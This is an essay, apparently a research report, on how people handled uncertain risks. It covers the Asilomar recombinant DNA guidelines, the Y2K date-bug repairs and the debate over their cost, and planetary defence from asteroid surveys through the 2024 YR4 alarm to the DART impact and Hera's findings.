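The central rule at Asilomar, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The conference set out four levels of physical containment and a class of experiments that nobody should attempt yet. It also recommended biological containment, which means using organisms that would not survive an escape.

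The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The levels of physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory with good technique to one with airlocks and filtered air. Experiments with DNA from species closely related to humans generally required stricter containment, because that DNA seemed more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. For some experiments, scientists could use a less secure laboratory if they chose a weaker bacterium.

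Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred such a bacterium by accumulating mutations in a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The result, χ1776, could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so a cell growing without a supply of it would burst. The strain also could not make thymine, one of the four bases in DNA, and was killed by bile salts, which are plentiful in the human gut. No single mutation could undo all of these weaknesses. But Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed.

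How much the rules would have helped against a real danger depends on how severe the danger was. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but they would delay disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

### How the danger shrank

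In the late 1970s NIH scientists tested something close to a worst case. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria rarely infected the mice and were far less dangerous than the virus. NIH began loosening its guidelines at the end of the decade, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

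Grace concludes that the dangers of recombinant DNA were close to non-existent. The biologists may still have been right to act, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify a pause. They expected to relax the rules as they learned more, and the physical precautions improved general laboratory safety at a time when newcomers to the field were handling microbes carelessly.

Szilárd was right about the danger but could not get others to act together in time, while the biologists agreed on how to handle a danger that turned out to be much smaller than they feared. One reason for the difference is that Szilárd had no job in 1939, whereas the signatories of the 1974 letter were leaders in their field. The biologists also had a funder who could enforce the rules. Perhaps most importantly, their agreement could survive a few defections, because a laboratory that broke the rules did not make everyone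 else's precautions pointless, whereas one French paper was enough to ruin Szilárd's plan.

The biologists also did not have to act on a distant forecast. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the conference spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when a danger seems immediate, but weak evidence for starting fifteen years early.

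### What the conference left out

The Asilomar organisers deliberately excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored commercial and other uses. Critics also noted that the organisers had left out relevant experts in health and environmental science. Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. That may well be how to get agreement in a few days, but it doesn't answer Krimsky's complaint that some dangers were never discussed.

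A treaty already covered one of those dangers, biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Baltimore believes that worries about recombinant DNA probably drew attention away from weapons made with natural germs, which he still considered more promising to an attacker than engineered ones.

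*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces concern about recombinant DNA to a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where Berg described his research and about eighty people argued until midnight about the hazards and promise of genetic engineering. This was two years before the American meeting that is usually credited as the starting point.

At a recent meeting on the legacy of Asilomar, one group discussed engineered organisms meant for release, such as crops or microbes that clean up pollution. The organiser's account, *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, traces the difficulty of governing them to 1975, when scientists largely equated safety with physically containing engineered organisms. Containment doesn't suit organisms meant for release, because a bacterium bred to die outside the laboratory cannot clean up a polluted field.

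## Repairing computers before the year 2000

The engineers who repaired computers before the year 2000 knew the fault was real because programmers had created it, whereas the biologists at Asilomar did not know whether the organism they feared could exist. Even so, people still disagree about whether the repairs were worth the money.

### How two missing digits cause errors

Early programmers wrote 1969 as 69 because memory was expensive. It cost about a million times as much in 1960 as in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* estimates that leaving out the "19" saved around 1 per cent of data storage, enough to be worth doing. Programmers also expected their work to be short-lived. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later ran the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress that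 he had never imagined them lasting more than a few years (Martyn Thomas, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, 2017).

Programs that store years as two digits can sort, compare and subtract dates incorrectly when the century changes. Such a program lists a payment from January 2000 ahead of one from December 1999, because 00 sorts before 99. To find the age of someone born in 1960, it subtracts 60 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 it gets 99 − 60 = 39, which is right. In 2000 it gets 00 − 60 = −60. If it ignores the minus sign, it returns 60 for a person who is 40, and people may not notice, because 60 is a believable age.

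Some errors appeared years before 2000. Thomas reports that in 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States was invited to join a class of four-year-olds, because her birth year was recorded as "88" and 92 − 88 = 4.

Some programmers also got the leap year wrong. Years ending in 00 are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is. Programmers who assumed that every fourth year was a leap year therefore got 2000 right, while those who knew the exception for years ending in 00 but not the 400-year rule got it wrong.

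### Expanding the year, or guessing the century

The thorough repair was to expand the year field from two digits to four in every program, file and database. Engineers first had to find the dates, often in undocumented code. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study (Brown and Campbell, 1999), reports that the railway company Union Pacific expected to need 200,000 hours for 12 million lines of code. The corrections were fairly cheap. Most of the money went on searching and testing, because a change in one place could break something elsewhere. Some experts found that 5 to 10 per cent of repaired and extensively checked software was still defective. Engineers replacing today's encryption face a similar search through old systems, but without a known deadline.

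A quicker repair, called windowing, did not change the stored data. The programmer chose a pivot, and the program read two-digit years below it as 20xx and the rest as 19xx. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 19 as 2019 and 65 as 1965. But it also reads 20 as 1920, so on 1 January 2020 it treats the date as 1 January 1920. A higher pivot delays this error but makes the program misread more dates from the early twentieth century, because two digits can distinguish only a hundred years.

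The software writer Robert Glass called this a "pay me now, and pay me later" problem. He criticised a consultant's advice to use 50 as the pivot and pointed out that other companies might choose 60 or 70. A record dated 55 could then mean 1955 at one company and 2055 at another.

An estimated 80 per cent of computers received the windowing repair, according to a New Scientist article by Donna Lu that Shannon (2020) reposted. Some of those windows ended in January 2020. Thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts (*The Pull of the Present*, 2020). The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight, and its developers released a fix within a day. The makers of Splunk, a program that 92 of the 100 largest US companies used, found a 2020 date fault in November 2019 and corrected it in time, according to Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly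 From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020).

New York's parking meters also began rejecting cards. News reports put them on the same list, but they may not belong there, since Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) attributes the failure to an anti-fraud setting that the operator had not updated.

Windowing only postponed the fault, but the failures of 2020 were small, presumably because most owners had replaced or updated their systems by then or had chosen a later pivot year. The programmers of the 1960s had also counted on their systems being replaced in time, but many were still in use as 2000 approached.

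### Three decades of warnings

As early as 1965, the designers of the Multics operating system gave the date and time a 71-bit field that could store dates long after 2000, according to SRI, a research institute in California.

Bob Bemer, a computer scientist at Honeywell, warned about two-digit years in "What's the Date?", published in the company's journal in 1971, and again in a more widely read magazine in 1979. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* lists both articles. Time's *The History And The Hype* reports that he met only derision. IBM had made two-digit years the industry's habit, and the four-digit standard that the International Standards Organization adopted in the 1970s could not change that. Around 1974, the Pentagon promised to adopt dates that would work after 1999, but it did nothing.

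In September 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager published *Doomsday 2000*, which compared the industry to a driver who can see a crash coming. He added that, unlike in a real crash, time would not slow down (the computing research group RVS reproduces the passage). The industry had barely begun repairs when the article appeared. Thomas cites a British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995, in which 70 per cent of IT managers but only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. Eight per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

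Some organisations started early. The US Social Security Administration began work in 1989, and the New York Stock Exchange finished a seven-year, $30 million project by the end of 1996. But Brown and Campbell estimate that the US spent about $30 billion a year from 1997, out of a total of about $100 billion, so most of the work came in the last three years.

One trigger for the repairs was pressure from auditors. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they might be unable to approve accounts without proof that the client's critical systems would keep working. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, says this set off a flurry of activity, which some suppliers exploited by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

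### Would an earlier start have been better?

Bemer was asking the industry to stop creating the fault in new programs, which would have required little more than extra storage, and storage was getting cheaper every year. Waiting for old systems to retire did not work, because programmers built new applications by modifying old ones. Brown and Campbell say that very few systems were entirely free of code or records from the 1970s and 1980s. Each year of delay therefore added to the eventual repair work.

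The case for repairing existing programs in the 1970s or 1980s is much weaker. Owners would have scrapped some of them anyway, and the tools for finding and testing dates improved greatly in the late 1990s. Engineers also learned which systems they didn't need to check. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's effort, gave the example of lifts in an interview for the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000). People assumed lifts were at risk until about a year of testing showed otherwise, so companies that started later could ignore them.

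The same thing happened on a larger scale with embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as pumps and traffic lights. In late 1998 and early 1999 the projected failure rate was 2 to 3 per cent. By the last quarter of 1999 testing had reduced that projection to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). If the later figure is right, a company that replaced all its chips early would have discarded about 100,000 sound ones for each faulty one.

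Large organisations could not wait for this knowledge. Koskinen said the big banks had worked for several years on systems with millions of lines of code, and would never have finished if they had started in early 1999. The federal government began coordinated work in 1995 and was still repairing systems in mid-1999. The budget for its repairs started below $3 billion and nearly tripled as the work proved harder than expected.

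The right time to start therefore depended on the job. The industry should have changed its habits in the 1970s, or at the latest when memory became cheap. A bank needed to start repairs several years ahead, but a small business could reasonably wait until 1999 and use what others had learned.

### What the repairs cost

The cost to the US government is the firmest figure. The Office of Management and Budget put it at $8.34 billion, according to the Senate committee. Estimates for the whole country and the world vary much more:

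| Scope | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Brown and Campbell, from several published estimates, for 1995 to 2001 |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation, a market research firm |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a research firm that advised on Y2K |
| World | About $200 billion | Koskinen, who assumed that the US total was nearly half |
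| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

Koskinen dismissed the early worldwide forecasts of $300 billion to $600 billion as "pretty much guesses", but his own figure depends on a guess about America's share. It is also unclear how much of the spending was extra. Many companies replaced old systems two or three years ahead of schedule instead of repairing them, and Koskinen thought the government had done so in 20 to 25 per cent of cases. Those companies also got newer and better equipment, so not all of the spending was a cost of avoiding date errors.

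Much of the cost came from finding out which equipment was faulty, so one company's test results could save another company money. But a company that mistakenly published an assurance that equipment would work might be sued. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law on 19 October 1998, limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith and eased some antitrust concerns about competitors cooperating. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits. The Senate committee credits both laws with encouraging cooperation, though the committee's leaders had promoted them.

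A leap-year failure on 31 December 1996 shows how valuable a warning could be. According to Thomas, the control system at an aluminium plant calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On the last day of the leap year it got zero, which its programmers had not allowed for, and it shut down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard what had happened, switched to manual control and avoided millions of dollars in losses.

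### What failed at the rollover

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures, most of them minor and quickly corrected. It could not check them first-hand. The most serious American case was probably a military intelligence satellite system, which failed in its ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Elsewhere in the United States:

- a bank's computer delayed $50 million of Medicare payments by a day;
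- 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down because they read the year as 1900;
- the security system at a federal building in Omaha froze with the doors open;
- some shops charged customers' credit cards twice because they had not installed a free software update.

Abroad, a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat, and a court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. Hospitals in several countries reported trouble with dialysis machines and other equipment.

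The repair work itself caused some of the damage. Emergency telephone systems in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K testing on 29 December 1999. In Milwaukee, a telephone company's new Y2K-compliant software put so many errors in the directory's government listings that the company agreed to reprint the listings.

In Sheffield, England, a date error gave pregnant women wrong prenatal screening results. This was potentially far more harmful than a stopped slot machine, and it was harder to catch because a wrong risk estimate can look like a normal result.

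### Was the spending necessary?

The uneventful start to 2000 is the best-known case of the preparedness paradox. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) accepted that the full threat would never be known because the repairs had succeeded. That reasoning assumes the repairs were what prevented serious failures. A better test is to look at what happened to people who did not prepare.

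In *The Y2K scare* (2005), John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a public sceptic before the rollover, compares those who prepared heavily with those who did little and concludes that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe largely ignored the problem, yet neither suffered serious disruption. Small firms and schools in English-speaking countries also did little and had few problems. He argues that for most systems it would have been better to "fix on failure", repairing them only after they broke.

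Quiggin blames incentives for the overspending. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and would face blame, or a lawsuit, if something did, while one who recommended a full repair could always credit the repair if January passed without serious failures. This convincingly explains why people might overspend, but it doesn't show that they did, because the same incentives would exist if the danger were real.

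One weakness of the comparison with Italy is that Italians used software and equipment from companies that had already repaired them for other customers. In *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a newspaper report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, Motorola says that its $225 million budget included help for Asian suppliers and support for paging and radio networks in Italy. Late starters could also copy other people's solutions or set their clocks back. Quiggin answers that if inheriting repairs worked so well, Australia should have done it too, though not everyone could have done this, because somebody had to do the repairs first.

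By Quiggin's own account, Italy did work on its critical systems, although critics thought its efforts inadequate. Its experience is therefore evidence for repairing critical systems and leaving the rest, which is roughly the policy he recommends. We cannot tell from it what would have happened to a large bank that left its old software alone, because the major banks all worked on theirs.

Defenders of the spending also say that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international centre, though reliable news services had reported many in some of them. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that people abroad were embarrassed and kept quiet, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Before the rollover, more than 70 per cent of surveyed companies had already had Y2K errors, almost all without the public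 noticing. These reports show that the fault was common, but they support Quiggin's argument more than his opponents', because they also show that companies could usually repair a failure before it hurt anyone.

Tests give the most direct evidence of what the repairs prevented. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, found that 83 used dates, and found faults in 4 per cent of those, or about three machines. Even three mattered, because a faulty controller might undercook food. Both companies would otherwise have discovered these faults in January. The tests don't show how long repairs would have taken then, and Chrysler might have fixed its systems in a few hours, keeping the doors open in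 the meantime.

Quiggin also argues from what happened in 1999. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no failures of critical systems in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 is zero, even without further repairs. That is too confident, because if such failures were random and independent, a year in which three were expected would still have none about one time in twenty, and six would then be expected in 2000. Thomas also describes a credit card system whose failure in December 1999 delayed thousands of retailers and customers.

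Even if Quiggin is right about what people could have known by 1999, they would have learned it too late to save most of the money. American spending had peaked in 1998, at about $32 billion, according to Nextgov's *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999).

Koskinen claimed that if everyone had stopped work two years before the deadline, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. Nobody can test this claim, and he was defending his own programme, but it is plausible for large financial systems, which calculate with dates constantly. The evidence that checking every office machine was worthwhile is much weaker. Governments could have learned more by studying the results afterwards, but Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, produced a 17-page report that did not analyse costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anyone had changed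 their mind.

### The next date, in 2038

Unix and the many operating systems that follow its conventions, including Linux, measure time by counting seconds from the start of 1970. Older systems store the count in 32 bits, one of which marks whether the number is negative. The largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. A second later, the count on an unrepaired system will become negative, and the system will read the date as 13 December 1901.

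In 2000 the Senate committee did not expect widespread problems in 2038. It reasoned that the fault came from a limit in particular software, whereas two-digit years had been a common programming habit, and that Y2K had made engineers more alert to date problems. The fix is to store the count of seconds in 64 bits, which is enough for about 292 billion years.

By December 2026 this was normal on new computers, so the remaining danger is mainly in older 32-bit devices and in files and databases that still use the smaller number. Some of these systems may fail well before 2038 because they have to calculate with later dates, such as the end of a fifteen-year loan taken out in 2026. Programs failed before 2000 for the same reason.

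## Planetary defence from the Spaceguard Survey to the DART impact

Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Unlike engineers, who know to the second when unrepaired computers will misread the date in 2038, they cannot say when the next impact will come until they have found the asteroid and worked out its orbit. Planetary defence, the effort to protect the Earth from asteroids and comets, has therefore mostly meant searching for near-Earth objects.

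### From a layer of clay to a comet on Jupiter

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their evidence was iridium, a metal much rarer in the Earth's crust than in meteorites because most of the Earth's iridium sank into the core. Near Gubbio in Italy, a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction held about thirty times as much iridium as the rock around it, and the team found a similar excess in Denmark and New Zealand. They multiplied the iridium in each square centimetre of clay by the Earth's surface area, compared the total with the iridium content of meteorites, and estimated that the asteroid was about 10 kilometres across. They argued that dust from the impact had blocked out the sun and stopped plants growing worldwide.

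Astronomers had known for decades that some asteroids cross the Earth's orbit. The new idea was that one impact could ruin harvests everywhere. Many geologists resisted the hypothesis until 1991, when researchers identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. NASA had already held a workshop on the danger in 1981, but it never formally published the report.

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. In response, Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects and how to stop them. The study on finding them became the Spaceguard Survey report of January 1992, named after a warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It proposed six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.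 Over 25 years they would find more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, roughly the size at which an impact would have global effects.

Nobody funded the six telescopes. In March 1993, Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that Jupiter's gravity had torn into about twenty pieces, all due to hit the planet in July 1994. Astronomers around the world watched the impacts, the largest of which left a dark mark about as wide as the Earth. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find the kilometre-sized objects within ten years, and in 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 per cent of them in a decade. Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025) also dates the formal programme from the comet.

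Astronomers learned little about the danger to the Earth from the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, because objects that size hit Jupiter thousands of times more often than they hit the Earth. But politicians were able to watch an impact that hurt no one, whereas in other fields work has often started only after a real disaster. Even so, eighteen years passed between the Alvarez paper and NASA's goal.

### Which goals NASA met

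NASA met the first goal about two years after the deadline, which was the end of 2008. In 2011 the agency announced, using data from an infrared space telescope, that astronomers had found about 93 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of them and estimates that 50 remain to be found, which makes the catalogue about 95 per cent complete.

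The search cost less than the 1992 Spaceguard report had estimated. As late as 2009 NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on it. Electronic detectors and faster computers let astronomers use smaller telescopes, including some that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites. There were also fewer asteroids to find. The report put the number larger than a kilometre at about 2,000, roughly twice the present estimate.

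One way to estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered is to check how often a telescope picks up one that is already in the catalogue. If 95 of the 100 large asteroids it detects are already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 95 per cent complete, after a correction for asteroids whose orbits make them hard to see.

The second goal was much harder. In 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which set NASA the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Asteroids of that size could devastate a region. They are about 25 times as numerous as kilometre-sized ones, and each reflects only about a fiftieth as much light. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it lacked the budget for this. It missed the deadline, and by April 2025 it had found approximately 45 per cent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's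 *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the figure at about 40 per cent of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026).

Progress has been slow. The share was 24 per cent in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. At the average pace since then, NASA would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s.

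Two new telescopes should speed this up. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which surveys the whole southern sky for many kinds of astronomy, became fully operational in late June 2026. By September it had found at least 35,000 new asteroids, 47 of them near-Earth, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. The worldwide totals do not yet show an increase. By the start of December, astronomers had discovered 2,698 near-Earth objects in 2026, a few hundred fewer than the year before, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

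The other telescope is NEO Surveyor, which NASA is building specifically for this search. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It will also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives a launch date of September 2027, or June 2028 at the latest. Funding constraints delayed the launch and helped raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

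NASA says NEO Surveyor's five-year survey is meant to find at least two-thirds of the unknown near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres. About 14,000 were missing in 2025, so finding two-thirds of them would add about 9,300 and make the catalogue roughly 82 per cent complete. NASA's goal was 90 per cent by 2020. The inspector general's office expects the telescope to need 10 to 12 years to reach that level, so NASA will probably get there in about 2038 or 2040.

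In a Pew survey that the auditors cite, six in ten Americans said that monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Yet in May 2025 the office that coordinates planetary defence had only one full-time civil servant. People seem willing to pay for protection against such a remote danger only if it is cheap and can be postponed.

### Why the search comes first

Finding an asteroid usually shows that it is not a threat. Asteroids wider than a kilometre hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so before anyone had searched, the chance of an impact in a given century was about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have now found about 95 per cent of them, and none is on course to hit in the next century. The chance of an impact from the remaining 5 per cent in that time is therefore about 1 in 100,000, a twentieth of the original figure.

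Nobody has deflected any of these asteroids. If none of the 874 was going to hit the Earth, finding them only showed that the Earth was already safe from them. The practical benefit of the survey lay in the small chance of finding one on a collision course while there were still decades to act. An older NASA statement, that completing the 140-metre catalogue would remove 99 per cent of the risk from undetected asteroids, should be read the same way, because any asteroid found to be on a collision course will still have to be deflected.

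Tracking can settle whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, as it did for Apophis, which is about 340 metres wide. Shortly after its discovery in 2004, astronomers gave it a chance of almost 3 per cent of hitting the Earth in 2029. They soon ruled that out, but other possible impacts remained, including one in 2068. In March 2021 astronomers bounced radar off it. The echo's delay gave the asteroid's distance, and the change in the echo's frequency gave its speed towards or away from the Earth. These measurements reduced the uncertainty in its 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few and ruled out the remaining impacts, as ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) describes.

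At the start of December 2026 astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids. The European Space Agency (ESA) listed 2,221 objects, about 5 per cent of that number, as having some chance of hitting Earth. Most are very small, and their chances of impact are typically much lower than 1 per cent, according to EarthSky.

The catalogue offers much less protection against comets that take centuries or longer to orbit the Sun. Astronomers usually discover one only as it approaches, perhaps a year or two before it would arrive. Such comets are a small part of the total danger, but further searching will not remove that part as it can for asteroids.

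### A false alarm that followed the rules

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days before. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to wreck a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

Two international groups that the United Nations endorsed in 2013 already had rules for such a case. The International Asteroid Warning Network brings together the observatories and institutions that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group the space agencies that might have to deflect one.

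| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | Any |
| Space agencies begin planning possible missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |
| Countries begin preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning two days later. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the energy it would release. Only Apophis had been rated higher. The space agencies met in Vienna and decided to keep observing the asteroid before recommending any action.

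On 18 February NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent, the highest anyone had calculated for an asteroid of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent the day after, and 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

Such a rise and collapse is normal. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers knew only that in December 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere along a narrow strip of space that included the Earth. Suppose every point on the strip were equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a strip 1.27 million kilometres long gives a 1 per cent chance of a hit. If further observations shorten the strip to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. A rising estimate is therefore no reason to expect further rises.

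The rules worked well, largely because the early steps took little money or effort. A 1 per cent chance of impact led to a notice, a meeting and more time on large telescopes, but not to evacuations or work on a spacecraft.

But astronomers were also lucky to settle the question before the asteroid, which was moving away, faded from view in the spring of 2025. It would not be visible again until 2028. Otherwise, governments would have had to choose between building a spacecraft for an asteroid that would probably miss and waiting until only four years were left before the possible impact.

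2024 YR4 was also too small to count towards the 2005 goal. Supercluster puts the number of near-Earth asteroids about 50 metres across at around 230,000, and no law requires NASA to find any fixed share of them.

### What DART did to its target

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first attempt to change the path of an asteroid. NASA wanted to find out whether a spacecraft could steer itself into a small asteroid at high speed, and how far the collision would shift the asteroid. The target was Dimorphos, a 151-metre-wide asteroid that orbits the 730-metre Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth.

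A small moon made a good target because it orbits its asteroid slowly. An asteroid circles the Sun at tens of kilometres a second, so a push of a few millimetres a second is very hard to detect. Dimorphos circled Didymos at only about 17.5 centimetres a second, so the same push would noticeably change how long each orbit took. Astronomers could time the orbit from Earth because the pair dims slightly whenever one body passes in front of the other.

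DART weighed 580 kilograms and was travelling at 6.1 kilometres a second when it hit the asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). NASA had defined minimum success as a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period of 11 hours 55 minutes. The impact shortened the period by about 33 minutes, 27 times the minimum.

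The change in speed can be calculated from the change in period. DART struck Dimorphos almost head-on and slowed it down, so it dropped into a tighter orbit, which takes less time to complete. For a nearly circular orbit, a small percentage change in speed changes the period by three times that percentage. The period fell by 33 minutes from 11 hours 55 minutes, or 4.6 per cent, so the impact changed the orbital speed of 17.5 centimetres a second by about 1.5 per cent, or about 2.7 millimetres a second.

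That is more than the spacecraft's momentum alone could have done. Its momentum, mass times speed, was 580 kg × 6,100 m/s, or about 3.5 million kg m/s. Dimorphos has a mass of roughly 4.3 billion kg. If DART had simply buried itself in the surface, the asteroid's speed would have changed by 3.5 million ÷ 4.3 billion, which is 0.82 millimetres a second.

The rest of the push came from debris. The impact threw rock and dust back into space, and the recoil pushed the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust gas pushes a rocket. Scientists describe this with the momentum enhancement factor, beta:

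speed change = beta × spacecraft mass × spacecraft speed ÷ asteroid mass

With no recoil, beta is 1. The figures above give 2.7 ÷ 0.82, or about 3.3. In 2023 the physicist Andrew Cheng and colleagues published a higher value, 3.6, because their calculation included the angles at which the spacecraft arrived and the debris left. By either value, the debris gave Dimorphos more than twice as much momentum as the spacecraft did.

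The uncertainty in beta is large because nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos. Cheng's team estimated it from the asteroid's volume and an assumed density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre. If the real density is between 1,500 and 3,300, beta could be between 2.2 and 4.9. The figure of 2.7 millimetres a second is much more certain because it comes from timing the orbit.

### Hera's first pictures

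ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos in November 2026, after a two-year journey, to examine the result of the DART impact. Before it arrived, scientists thought the impact might have dug an enormous crater in Dimorphos, changed the asteroid's shape or left it looking much the same. "The answer turns out to be all three at once," Patrick Michel, the mission's lead scientist, said in Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026). One entire side of Dimorphos is now a flattened crater, according to ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026), while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022.

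Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth. Astronomy Now reports that Dimorphos is now tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders, ranging in size from a football to a washing machine, are moving around the two asteroids. The Hera team may have to change how it brings the spacecraft closer because of the boulders.

A crater that wide suggests Dimorphos is a loose heap of rubble. This would help explain why it moved further than models had predicted, since loose material is easy to throw off. Other asteroids may be built differently, so engineers can't assume a beta of 3.6 for them. A solid one might throw off much less debris and move less, while a weaker one might break up and send several pieces towards Earth.

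Hera was due to move closer in December 2026 and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will study the asteroid's interior. The mission is also meant to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which will remove the main uncertainty in beta. Hera is a good example of getting feedback on a defence before anyone needs it, though the feedback comes from only one asteroid.

### How much difference a few years make

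A change of 2.7 millimetres a second sounds trivial, but its effect grows with time. In a straight line, the asteroid would end up 2.7 millimetres out of place for every second that passed. In an orbit around the Sun the displacement grows about three times as fast, for the same reason that the period of Dimorphos changed by three times the percentage of its speed. An asteroid that someone speeds up or slows down takes a different time to go round, and falls further behind or ahead on each lap. So, roughly:

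displacement = 3 × speed change × time

Over ten years, or about 316 million seconds, the displacement is 3 × 0.0027 m/s × 316 million s, or about 2,600 kilometres. The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would still hit it. After 25 years the displacement is about one Earth radius.

| Time before impact | Displacement from a push of 2.7 mm/s | Push needed to move one Earth radius |
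|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 260 km | 67 mm/s |
| 5 years | 1,300 km | 13 mm/s |
| 10 years | 2,600 km | 6.7 mm/s |
| 25 years | 6,400 km | 2.7 mm/s |
| 50 years | 12,800 km | 1.3 mm/s |

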